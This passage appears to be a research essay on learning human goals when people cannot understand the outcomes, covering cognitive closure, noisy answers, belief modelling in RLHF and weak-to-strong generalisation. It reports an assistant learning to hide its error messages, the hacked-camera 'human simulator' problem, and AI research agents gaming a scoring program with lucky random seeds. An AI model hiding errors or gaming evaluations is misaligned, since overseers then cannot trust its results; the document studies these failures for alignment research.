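In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

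Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had very few players, the new puzzles may have been easier, and the lessons may only have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. A comparison group that attempted both sets without studying AlphaZero's continuations would have helped to separate these explanations. How new the concepts were is also unclear. AlphaZero's games produced a wider range of internal activity than human games in one late layer of the network (8,269 independent dimensions against 7,857), but the ideas often combined familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. The researchers also admit that it isn't immediately clear what the examples of a single concept have in common.

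The result is still some evidence that people can acquire a machine's concepts. But the players were among the best in the world, and a beginner would probably have learned much less, so the comprehensible set depends on who is answering. A system could put its hardest questions to experts, but an expert who understands an outcome better than the user may not want the same things. That problem didn't arise in the chess study because everyone agreed that the aim was to win.

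Later work has had less success with written explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to teach people how to find faults in electrical circuits by choosing the most informative test. With eight equally likely faults, a test that divides them four and four provides one bit of information, while a test that divides them one and seven provides only about 0.54. A program learned the strategy as explicit rules, and language models turned the rules into explanations. The researchers measured the benefit of an explanation as

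E = τ_ex − τ_h,

where τ_ex is the average score of people who receive the explanation and τ_h is the average score of people who study examples on their own.

AI judges rated the machine-written explanations above hand-written templates from earlier studies, but in the human trial the machine-written explanations helped people no more than studying alone. Short explanations by experts did help people who started at a higher level. Ai and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. They also report that in earlier experiments, hand-written templates taught people a winning strategy for a simple game and helped them rediscover a method of sorting lists. Across those experiments, explanations became counterproductive when following them took more effort than solving the problem unaided.

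A system therefore can't assume that a person understands an outcome just because its explanation meets its own standards. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests asking the learner to predict whether a machine's concept applies to new examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which people must use what they have learned to solve problems or design experiments that were previously beyond them. A system could use tests like these before a disambiguation query to check that the person understands the options. The tests would not show whether the person then chose the right option, since the machine has no correct answer to compare the choice with.

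### Closed to human minds

All the remedies so far assume that people could understand the case with enough help. The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that this is false for at least one subject. In a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem, he called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property. A rat may be closed to a property that a monkey can grasp, but the property is still real. McGinn argued that humans are closed to the property of the brain that explains consciousness. If he is right, people may never have a theory they can use to determine whether a molecular computer is happy.

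A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of a question, let alone answer one. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, asks whether people, too, are unable to conceive of some equally basic ideas that they would need in order to understand reality. This would differ from ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand what knowing it would mean.

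One of his arguments comes from evolution. Brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should have given people only the abilities they needed to survive as hunter-gatherers, and it would be surprising if these were enough to understand everything. Another argument is statistical. Every other species lacks some ability needed to understand the world. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have had a property, the next has it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). With billions of species, the probability that humans also lack such an ability is almost 1.

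Wolpert admits the statistical argument is crude. It treats humans as a random draw from all species, although only humans built the science that shows what the others are missing. The evolutionary argument is stronger, but by the same reasoning, people should never have been able to develop quantum physics, which was of no use to hunter-gatherers. Wolpert's explanation is that culture and technology extended people's abilities, which in turn improved culture and technology.

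The main reply to the idea of closure is that tools extend what people can understand. People can hold only about seven items in working memory, but with a pencil they can keep track of hundreds. Language and writing also let one person build on the work of thousands of others. Wolpert accepts that such tools have greatly expanded the abilities people started with, but doubts that they have added any wholly new ones. All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, as does human language. He thinks this may reflect a limit of the people who made the mathematics, much as ants might describe the whole universe in terms of scent trails.

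Noam Chomsky and Daniel Dennett have marvelled at how many sentences a finite vocabulary can produce, but Wolpert is struck by how restricted all those sentences are. Mathematicians study infinitely long sentences using finite ones, and Wolpert argues that these finite descriptions only refer to things people can't hold in their minds.

Someone who only has to say what they want may not need to imagine an outcome, as long as they can refer to it. For example, anyone can reject a plan that would cause a billion deaths, even though nobody can really imagine that many. A more serious difficulty is that a query is a finite string of words or symbols, or a picture that a computer can store as one. If the important feature of an outcome can't be expressed in that form, the system can't include it in the question, and the person may answer confidently without knowing that anything is missing.

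Wolpert concedes that present-day reasoning can't settle whether such features exist. People can neither confirm nor rule out something they can't conceive of. He suggests that brain implants might one day extend what people can conceive, or that people could put the question to more capable descendants or machines. Those successors might be able to identify what humans had missed, but their judgment of an outcome would reflect their own preferences, which may not match the original person's.

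### Understanding without an opinion

A person can also understand a case completely and still have no settled opinion on it. For example, someone might know exactly how a drug that removes grief would affect them and still not know whether they would want to take it. Soares mentions the related difficulty that people have poor insight into their own goals and the standards they judge by. More facts or better explanations won't necessarily help in these cases. The person may need time to reflect, and until they have made up their mind, the system has no correct label to learn.

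### How long the obstacles would last

Missing facts are usually a temporary obstacle. Missing concepts are at least sometimes temporary too, since the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's from a few examples in a limited time. Nobody knows how many of its other concepts people could learn, or whether concepts outside chess would be harder. Excessive length is temporary for any particular plan, but the problem returns whenever systems produce longer plans faster than people can read them. Some hidden faults become visible as soon as someone makes the right comparison, while an encrypted message could stay hidden for as long as its key remains secret and nobody breaks the code. Only closure in principle would be permanent by definition, at least for human minds as they are now.

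A temporary obstacle to understanding can still last too long for a system that needs an answer soon. For example, people in the tenth century would have had to wait about nine hundred years for the discovery of the facts behind the air conditioner.

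## What does a system learn from answers given without understanding?

Someone who doesn't understand a disambiguation query can admit it, guess, or give a confident answer that rests on a mistake. An admission usually leaves the system as uncertain as before. The system can learn from guesses if enough of them are right. A confident mistake is more dangerous because it can lead the system to settle on the wrong goal and stop asking.

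### When nobody can answer

In the enumeration procedure for KWIK learning, each correct label removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with k hypotheses outputs "don't know" at most k − 1 times. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes memory as the procedure's main drawback, because the learner must store every remaining hypothesis and there may be exponentially many.

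A learner that asks about goals may also fail to get its labels. If the person replies "I can't tell", the learner can't rule out any hypothesis. After m such replies, the limit on the number of "don't know" responses rises to (k − 1) + m, and nothing in the procedure limits m. For example, a learner with two hypotheses needs only one informative answer to choose between them. It can return "don't know" a thousand times without getting that answer if it keeps meeting cases where the hypotheses disagree and the person can't understand the outcomes.

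The learner still makes no mistakes, provided the true hypothesis is on its list. But it may never stop asking, so it no longer meets the KWIK standard.

An answer of "I can't tell" carries some information if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Someone who wanted only as many smiles as possible could judge a strange outcome by counting the smiles, so hesitation suggests that a person wants something harder to judge. If the person would be equally likely to hesitate under both hypotheses, the system learns nothing from the hesitation about which goal they meant.

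### Guesses that are sometimes right

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and the person picks the wrong one with probability e, whichever is true. The system starts with one bit of uncertainty. After the answer, its remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy of e,

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

so the answer carries 1 − H(e) bits of information. A system that knows e should multiply its odds on the hypothesis the person picked by (1 − e)/e.

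| Error rate e | Information in one answer | Odds multiply by | Answers that guarantee a 99% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 9 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 bits | 2.3 | 58 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 bits | 1.2 | 922 |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 | no number is enough |

The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance of a wrong majority among n independent answers by exp(−2n(½ − e)²). The bound is cautious, and five answers are actually enough at an error rate of 0.1. Answers quickly become less informative as people become less reliable. One answer from someone who is right 90% of the time carries about 73 times as much information as one from someone who is right 55% of the time.

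The learner also has to change its procedure, because plain enumeration would discard the true hypothesis after a single wrong label. Li and colleagues describe a method for noisy labels that adds up each candidate's squared errors on cases where the candidates disagree, and drops the worse one only after enough of these cases.

These methods work only if the errors are independent. Asking one person the same question 922 times would mostly produce the same answer. Asking 922 different people may not help either, because people who lack the same fact tend to make the same mistake. A large crowd in the tenth century would have been no better than one person at judging the blueprint of an air conditioner.

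### Confident mistakes

If a system knows that a person is wrong 90% of the time, it can reverse their answers and learn as much as it would from someone who is right 90% of the time. Problems arise when the system misjudges how reliable the person is.

The system could try to measure the person's error rate with test questions. Li and colleagues give a bound under which ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations are enough to estimate a coin's bias to within ε with probability 1 − δ. The same bound applies to the error rate, so 738 test questions would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But somebody must already know the right answers to these questions, so most of them will concern familiar cases, and the person's error rate may be different on unfamiliar ones.

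Suppose the person does well on the test, and the system assumes from then on that they are right 90% of the time. It now asks 20 questions about unfamiliar outcomes to find out which of two goals they meant. The person misunderstands the outcomes and gives 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Each answer multiplies the odds on the hypothesis it supports by 9. If the odds were even at the start, the odds on the true hypothesis become

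9⁸ / 9¹² = 1/9⁴ = 1/6,561.

The system now assigns a probability of more than 99.98% to the wrong goal. If the person keeps making mistakes at the same rate, further questions will raise that probability. After 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, the system's odds against the true goal are about 10¹⁹ to 1.

If the person had instead said "I can't tell" 20 times, and was equally likely to say so under either hypothesis, the odds would still be even. A system designed to act only when it is 99.9% sure would then keep waiting. After the 20 answers given without understanding, it would act on the wrong goal, and it would stop asking because it asks only when it is in doubt. The people involved might notice nothing wrong, since the system consulted them and did what their answers implied.

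A careful system could catch this failure. Someone who is right 90% of the time gives 12 or fewer right answers out of 20 only about four times in 10,000. The answers are therefore very unlikely under the wrong hypothesis and even less likely under the true one, which should make the system doubt the 90% figure. But this check works only because the person was inconsistent. If all 20 answers had been wrong, they would have looked just like those of a reliable person who wanted the other goal. A missing fact can easily produce such consistent errors, because it affects every case in which the fact matters.

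The system could also try to learn the error rate and the goal together from the same answers. But the 20 answers fit the true goal with an error rate of 60% exactly as well as they fit the other goal with an error rate of 40%. Either way, the probability of that sequence of answers is 0.4⁸ × 0.6¹². *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a more general result by Mindermann and Armstrong that, without further assumptions, a learner can't work out both what a person values and how they choose.

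### The cat and the hacked camera

Paul Christiano, who suggested that systems attach reports to their actions, set out a model in 2021 that shows how an honest answer can point to the wrong hypothesis. In this model, a person's world model has four parts:

- S, the set of possible histories of the world;
- P, a probability distribution over those histories;
- Ω, the set of possible observations, such as videos;
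- O, a function that gives the observation each history would produce.

The AI has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and function O′, but it shares the observations Ω with the person. It may describe the world quite differently, for example by tracking small parts that move continuously where a person sees whole objects. A map c from S′ to S translates the AI's histories into the person's terms.

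When somebody asks a question q about an observation ω, the AI could answer it in either of two ways:

intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

human answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

The AI gives the intended answer by using its own world model to work out what probably happened, then translating the result. It gives the human answer by working out what the person would believe after seeing ω.

Suppose an AI is asked "Is there a cat in the room?" about a video of a cat. If the camera is working and the cat is real, the intended answer and the human answer are both yes. But if somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat that isn't there, and the AI can tell, the intended answer is no. The human answer is still yes, because the video looks convincing and the person thinks such hacks are rare. The map c translates a fake cat as a fake cat, but an AI that answers according to what the video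 would lead a person to believe says yes in both cases.

"Give the intended answer" and "give the human answer" are two hypotheses about what people want from the AI, and they imply different answers for convincing fakes. Suppose the AI makes a disambiguation query by showing a person a convincing fake video of a cat and asking whether there is a cat. The person honestly says yes. A learner that used enumeration would then discard the correct hypothesis, "give the intended answer", after one question.

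Taylor and colleagues give a similar example in which people train a system to put food in a room. The system learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food appears. These signals fit both the goal of providing a sandwich and the goal of making an object that looks like a sandwich and has the same weight. Better sensors would be harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that they would be enough for highly capable systems.

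Developers could hack some cameras themselves and label those videos correctly. This would rule out the human answer for the kinds of fakes they thought of, but might not for a fake that nobody knew how to make. In that case, the AI would follow whichever rule its training had favoured. Christiano worried that training might favour the human answer because it is simpler. It requires only a description of how the person sees the world, while the intended answer also requires c, which may be very complicated. He was not confident in this argument and acknowledged that c might be simple.

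One of Christiano's suggestions was to require similar translations for similar situations. If a camera hack gradually becomes less convincing, a person will at some point notice it, and their answer will switch abruptly from "cat" to "hacked camera", while the intended translation is "hacked camera" throughout. He found the idea appealing but couldn't see how to make it work, because it is hard to teach an AI which situations in its own world model count as similar.

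### Training on what people think they saw

Lang and colleagues study what happens when developers train a system on judgments of this kind. They consider reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of results and the system learns to produce the sort they prefer. In the usual mathematical model, a person prefers result s to result s′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(s) − G(s′)))),

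where G is the value they place on a result and β measures how consistently they choose the better one. If people see everything that happened, unlimited comparisons reveal every difference in value, which is enough to find the best behaviour. If they see only part of it, they compare the values they expect given what they saw. A standard RLHF system then learns those expected values and treats them as the real ones.

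In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. A user who sees no message about a program can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If the user isn't suspicious enough, no message looks better than an error message, so the assistant learns to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for settings in which the state of the world fully determines what people see. They compare behaviour that only looks best to people with behaviour that is best but doesn't look it. The first kind must make people overestimate the results more, accept a real loss to stop people from underestimating them, or do both. The theorem covers people who can't see what happened, but a person who sees everything and misunderstands it can make the same errors of judgment. Later work models both problems together.

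### Working back from beliefs to values

In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a learner could still use this approval if it had information about what the people believed. It would infer that they liked grasping and would not reward the hand for hovering in front of the ball.

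People's stated preferences depend on their beliefs as well as their values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

Lang and Forré describe each outcome x by a list λ(x), which gives the true strength of every feature the person cares about. A second list, b(o), gives the strengths that the person believes are present when they see o. If R lists how much they value each feature, then

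true value of x = λ(x) · R

person's score for o = b(o) · R,

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The learner observes the scores. If it also knows b, it can try to solve for R, and it can then use λ to work out the true values.

A simplified version of one of their examples has two features, "the program works" and "the program has a security flaw". Program A works but has a security flaw, which a reviewer misses. Its true features are (1, 1), but the reviewer believes they are (1, 0) and gives it a score of 2. A learner that treats this score as a rating of the true features would infer that working programs with a security flaw are worth 2. A learner that is given the reviewer's beliefs would infer only that a working program without a flaw is worth 2.

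The reviewer then looks at program B, which also works, and this time spots the flaw, so the believed features are (1, 1). The reviewer gives it a score of −3. Since working is worth 2, a flaw must be worth −5. The learner can now correct A's score to 2 − 5 = −3, even though the reviewer never found out about A's flaw.

The learner couldn't have done this without program B. The reviewer would have given A the same score whether the value of a flaw was −5 or +50. A million more programs with flaws that the reviewer missed would not have helped.

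Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs complete if it leaves no such ambiguity. Any two versions of R that the learner considers possible and that predict the same scores must then give every outcome the same true value. This holds if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the believed features of things the person has scored. In the example, the believed features are (1, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B. Subtracting A's features from B's gives (0, 1), which represents a flaw on its own, so the learner can build any combination of the two features. With A alone, it can build only multiples of (1, 0).

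Knowing something about the person's values in advance can make up for missing scores. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a learner needs a child's scores for four suitably varied stories to find out how she values four features. If it already knows that her liking for scary stories is exactly as strong as her dislike of moral lessons, three stories are enough.

The same method could help with the hacked camera. The developers could show the person a hack clumsy enough for them to recognise, and the learner could infer from their reaction how much they object to a fake. It could apply this to a perfect fake if it knew both that the camera was hacked and that the person believed the cat was real. It would then use a prediction of the human answer to interpret the person's feedback, and its own world model for the facts.

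### Features that nobody recognises

Completeness is hard to achieve when the person's beliefs leave out some relevant features. If the person never believes a feature is present, its entry is zero in every list b(o), so changing the feature's value by any amount r changes every score by 0 × r = 0. But if an outcome really contains an amount a of that feature, the outcome's true value changes by a × r. One such feature is enough to break completeness, unless the learner already knows something about how the person values it.

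Lang and Forré accept that their condition holds only if, for every bad feature that can occur, the person sometimes believes it is present. This requires less than understanding every case, and the reviewer met it despite missing the flaw in program A. Soares's imagined programmer, who has never heard of neutrons, would not meet it, because they would never recognise a diamond as radioactive. No number of scores from them would show how they value radioactivity. If they were taught about it, they could recognise it in some cases, and the learner could then work out how they value it in the rest.

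The model also assumes that R already contains a value for every relevant feature. This is reasonable for a reviewer who dislikes security flaws but misses one. But someone who lacks a concept may not have a settled view of it for the learner to discover.

Even when the person recognises every feature, the learner still has to know what the person believes. Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the person's values, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values. They also ran four tests on simple software-installation problems with a simulated person. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, while a learner that knew the person's beliefs found it in three. It failed in the fourth because the feedback left the values ambiguous. Lang and colleagues found the same ambiguity in one of the three successes, which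 they attribute to luck.

The simulated person's beliefs were known exactly, which would not be true of a real person. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which the learner itself can't see the full state of the world. There too, whether modelling beliefs improves estimates of what people value depends on how accurate the modelled beliefs are and on what preference data are available.

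Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model to supply both lists. Its internal representation of an outcome would stand in for the true features. To represent the person's beliefs, developers could prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. They would train a simple scoring rule on the human-like version to match the person's scores, then apply the rule to the full model. For this to work, a suitable linear translation between the AI's concepts and human ones would have to exist and preserve the person's beliefs, but the AI would not have to perform the translation explicitly.

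They had not tested this proposal and describe constructing the human-like version as its "most precarious assumption". An earlier version of an AI may know less than the final one without having the same blind spots as a person. If the earlier version noticed the flaw in program A, the learner would treat the reviewer's score of 2 as approval of a program with a known flaw.

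## Can an easier question settle the same ambiguity?

In Lang and Forré's example, the learner worked out what a missed security flaw meant to the reviewer from the reviewer's reaction to a flaw they did notice. A system can use a similar inference when it asks which of two goals a person meant. Any case in the two hypotheses' disagreement region, D, can separate them, so the system can look for a case the person understands instead of asking about the outcome it would choose.

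Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it but 4, 14 and 28 do not. Both "odd numbers" and "prime numbers" fit these answers. A system that settled on "odd" would also accept 9⁹⁹⁹, a number with 954 digits. But the two categories give different answers for 9 as well as for 9⁹⁹⁹. If the person says that 9 doesn't belong, the system can discard "odd" and everything it implies about enormous numbers.

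The same answers also fit narrower rules, such as "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "prime numbers between 3 and 19". Two questions about small numbers are enough to separate all four:

| Rule | 9 | 23 | 9⁹⁹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no |
| Prime | no | yes | no |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | no | no | no |

If the person says no to 9 and yes to 23, only the rule "prime" is left. A question about 9⁹⁹⁹ would be harder to answer and could also be less useful, because three of the four rules exclude that number.

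This is the main logical reply to the argument that questions outgrow people. That argument shows at most that the options a powerful system would pick lie outside the comprehensible set, U. For asking to fail, a stronger premise has to be true:

D ∩ U = ∅,

which means that no case separating the two hypotheses is one the person can judge. A single case in the overlap is enough to refute this, however many incomprehensible cases D also contains. With a longer list of hypotheses, the pessimist needs the premise to hold for the true goal and at least one dangerous rival.

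### Familiar cases that expose a wrong goal

An easier question is likely to settle the ambiguity when the hypotheses disagree about a feature that already varies in everyday life. In Hibbard's smiles example, a system that doesn't know whether a smile has to come from something with a brain could ask whether a room full of smiling dolls would meet the goal. Anyone can answer that without discussing chemistry, and a "no" would also count against molecular faces.

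In robotics, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied how to choose such questions. Their paper, *Asking Easy Questions*, pointed out that existing methods chose questions whose answers the robot was most uncertain about, without considering how hard they were for people to answer. Their method weighed the robot's uncertainty about the answer against the person's. In simulations and a user study, it produced easier questions and learned people's preferences faster.

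In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot work out what its teachers had neglected. In their example, a person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just thinking about something else.

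In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates a particular movement is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … + βₖθₖφₖ),

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the movement, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, that term is zero for every value of θᵢ, so more demonstrations of the same kind would reveal nothing about how much the person cares.

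The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations. People who are trying to keep a cup upright do so nearly every time, but the distance to a laptop varies if they aren't thinking about it. The robot compares this variation with simulated examples, then names the feature it is unsure about ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations.

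Some features vary because they don't matter, such as the distance to an apple. Soares had worried that a system might ask about wind patterns before it asked about brains. In one set of simulations, Merker and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model remove features a typical person would consider irrelevant. This works only to the extent that the language model correctly predicts what people care about.

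Twelve people then taught a real robot arm, which either gave them no guidance, showed them what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. On a normalised scale, the new demonstrations improved the learned goal by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened it by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned. People who had only watched the robot often misidentified what it had got wrong.

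Part of this advantage came from the learning method, which weighted people's demonstrations on the assumption that they had attended to any feature the robot named. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The researchers had also told participants about all four objectives in advance, and the robot always named the right feature.

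*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up later that year, replaced the extra demonstrations with a choice between two movements. The robot keeps what it has learned about the features its teachers handled well, assumes that irrelevant ones barely matter, and treats the neglected ones as unknown. It therefore tends to choose pairs of movements that differ in a neglected feature. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the better-chosen questions and an explanation of what to look for both improved learning, and each made the other more effective.

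These studies covered only cases inside U. The participants all knew what a laptop was and why spilling coffee on it would be bad, and the only difficulty was getting them to think about it. The results support asking well-chosen easy questions where such questions exist, but they don't show whether such questions exist for outcomes that depend on unfamiliar science.

### Goals that differ only where people go wrong

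We can easily construct two rules that give the same answer to every easy question. Suppose a person tests whether a number is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and calls it prime if none of them, other than the number itself, divides it exactly. This test is correct for every number from 2 to 168 and first fails at 169, which is 13 × 13.

Compare the rule "prime" with the rule "no factor from 2 to 11, apart from the number itself". Both fit the original seven answers. They disagree about 169, 221 and infinitely many other numbers, and the person is wrong about every one of them, so here D ∩ U is empty. If a system asks about 169, the person will say that it belongs, and the system will discard "prime".

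Better tools would let the person reject 169, which would show that this particular rule is wrong. For example, they could use a computer to try every divisor up to a million. But another rule, "no factor up to a million", agrees with "prime" on every number up to a trillion. The two rules first differ at 1,000,006,000,009 (the square of 1,000,003), which the computer check would wrongly accept.

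Christiano's example of the hacked camera has the same structure. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the established names for its two hypotheses: a "direct translator" gives what Christiano called the intended answer, and a "human simulator" gives the human answer. Suppose the AI's view of the room is accurate. The person judges every case in U correctly, so the two answers are the same there and no case in U is also in D. The overlap between U and D is therefore empty by definition, whatever the person knows.

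The person could tell the system that they want the truth even when they can't recognise it. This would help if the system already knew what they meant by "truth". But if it is still learning the word's meaning from the same labelled examples, both hypotheses remain. A human simulator would also correctly predict that the person would ask for the truth.

The overlap can also be empty because a feature has the same value in every case the person understands, as with radioactivity for Soares's programmer. A short physics lesson would solve that problem. The human simulator is harder to rule out because it changes along with the person. Each lesson removes some mistakes, but the new hypothesis "what this better-informed person would say" still matches every answer they give.

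The stronger premise is therefore plausible for some pairs of hypotheses and clearly false for others. It is least plausible for the standard examples of extreme optimisation, where the learned goal leaves out something ordinary, such as whether a smiling object is a person.

### When the right goal isn't on the list

An easy question can also mislead the system if the true goal isn't among its hypotheses. Suppose its only hypotheses are "odd" and "prime", and the person says that 9 doesn't belong. The system concludes that they meant "prime". But they may have meant "odd numbers that aren't perfect squares", which fits all seven original answers and also excludes 9. In that case, the system will wrongly reject 15, although the person could easily have told it that 15 belongs.

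This mistake happens because the system stopped asking once only one hypothesis was left, and it doesn't depend on any gap in the person's understanding. If the system had asked about 15, the answer would have contradicted that hypothesis and shown that the list was incomplete. So it makes sense to use some questions to test the last remaining hypothesis. Those tests can still miss the true goal if it differs from that hypothesis only outside U.

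A person's answer may also depend on something that changes between the easy case and the hard one. A parent might accept a smiling doll as a present without wanting dolls to replace people. If the system asks only whether the doll is good, it may take the parent's "yes" as support for the wrong rule. The easy case has to present the same choice as the hard one, and a system that is still learning what people care about may not know whether a given case does.

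### Could cautious guesses label everything?

After people label a set of easy cases, a system might try to extend those labels to harder cases by itself instead of asking. A program called a *reporter* would use the internal workings of a more capable system to answer the same question about other cases. *Automated ontology identification* is the task of finding a good reporter automatically from the easy labels.

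Some alignment researchers have argued that a useful method would have to meet two requirements. For safety, the reporter must never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may answer "no" too often. It must also answer "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set, since otherwise it would add nothing to what people can already label. A method that met both requirements could repeat its own success:

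1. People label the easy cases.
2. The method finds a reporter that answers "yes" to a new case. This answer must be right, because the reporter is never wrong when it answers "yes".
3. The new case joins the labelled set.
4. The method starts again with the larger set and finds another reporter, which adds at least one more case.

If the method can always find another suitable reporter, this process can stop only when every case has been labelled. A finite set of easy answers would then have settled every hard question.

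The researchers who made this argument find that conclusion hard to believe. They suspect that no method can meet both requirements, but admit they have no formal proof. Their reason is that people adjust their concepts to strange new cases according to what they care about, which the easy labels may not reveal. Suppose a robot surgeon could turn a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it could no longer digest ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Someone who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules could label thousands of healthy dogs and thousands of diamonds without giving any hint of this difference.

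One objection is that the method fails at the second step, so there is nothing to repeat. People might give the same label to every easy case in two settings, even though the right answer to some hard case is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A reporter that starts from the same information in both can't tell which setting it is in, so to be safe it must avoid answering "yes" in either. With prime numbers, for example, labels that stop at 168 fit both "prime" and "no factor from 2 to 11", so a reporter with nothing else to go on can't safely accept 169.

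The argument's defenders reply that this reasoning seems to rule out ordinary machine learning too. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs could have had a different distinction in mind, but classifiers usually learn the intended one. The comparison has some merit, but ordinary classifiers aren't guaranteed to always be right. That matters when a system treats its guesses as new labels. If each round of guesses has an independent 99% chance of being entirely correct, the chance that 100 rounds are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

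Repetition doesn't create information either, so the last reporter's answers have to come from the original labels, any further observations, and the assumptions the method used to extend them. The process could also continue forever without reaching every case. For example, a reporter could keep adding larger even numbers to its list of non-primes and never reach 169, which is odd but not prime.

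A reporter could instead extend the labels only as far as some weak assumptions allow and mark the remaining cases as ambiguous. It would still need a way to determine how far that is. Moving a dog, rotating it and replacing it with its mirror image are all simple geometrical changes, but only the last one kills the dog, so a label that holds after the first two may not hold after the third.

The objection about two settings seems correct that labels alone can't guarantee even one safe step beyond the cases they cover. Classifiers succeed because they are also biased towards some rules, such as simple ones. Whether that bias leads to the rule people meant depends on the system and the task, so it is partly a question for experiments.

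### Do lessons from easy cases carry over?

Experimenters can study this with tasks that have known answers. They train a model on easy cases or with labels from a poor teacher, then score it on cases that its training didn't properly cover.

Burns and colleagues introduced the version with a poor teacher in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. The researchers first train a small model on correct labels. They then train a larger model on the small model's labels, mistakes included, and train a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. They measure success as

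performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Recovering none of the gap means the student did no better than its teacher.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, applied this to judgments about which of two chat responses is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours and recovered 0.97. The agents' best method also worked in mathematics and coding, while another worked in mathematics but failed in coding. The team also tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, but the improvement of half a point was within the noise.

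The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored the predictions against those labels. They used the scores to decide which methods to keep, and sometimes exploited the scoring by choosing random seeds that happened to score well. Nobody could write such a program for outcomes that no one can judge. The result of 0.97 shows that a strong model can learn a great deal from a weak teacher, but the agents needed scores based on correct answers to discover how.

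The difference in ability between teacher and student may matter too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the two models were closer in size. That would be a bad sign for people supervising systems far more capable than themselves, although gains were also larger with larger students in the same experiments.

Early results from training on easy cases were encouraging. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Sun and colleagues reported that training models to produce answers on easy tasks didn't necessarily improve their performance on hard tasks, but training them to evaluate answers could.

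Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in more detail in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question was in six sets of questions. In their formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))). They divided each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

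Training usually helped most with groups of similar difficulty, and helped less as the gap in difficulty widened. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring groups but did much worse from about the middle of the range onwards. When the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than before training.

These results don't measure exactly what an overlap between D and U requires, because Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how hard models found them. That ranking was largely unrelated to human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. A case that no person understands might be easy for a machine, and lessons from people's answers might then carry over better than the study suggests. But a case only slightly harder for people might be much harder for the machine, and the lessons might then carry over less well.

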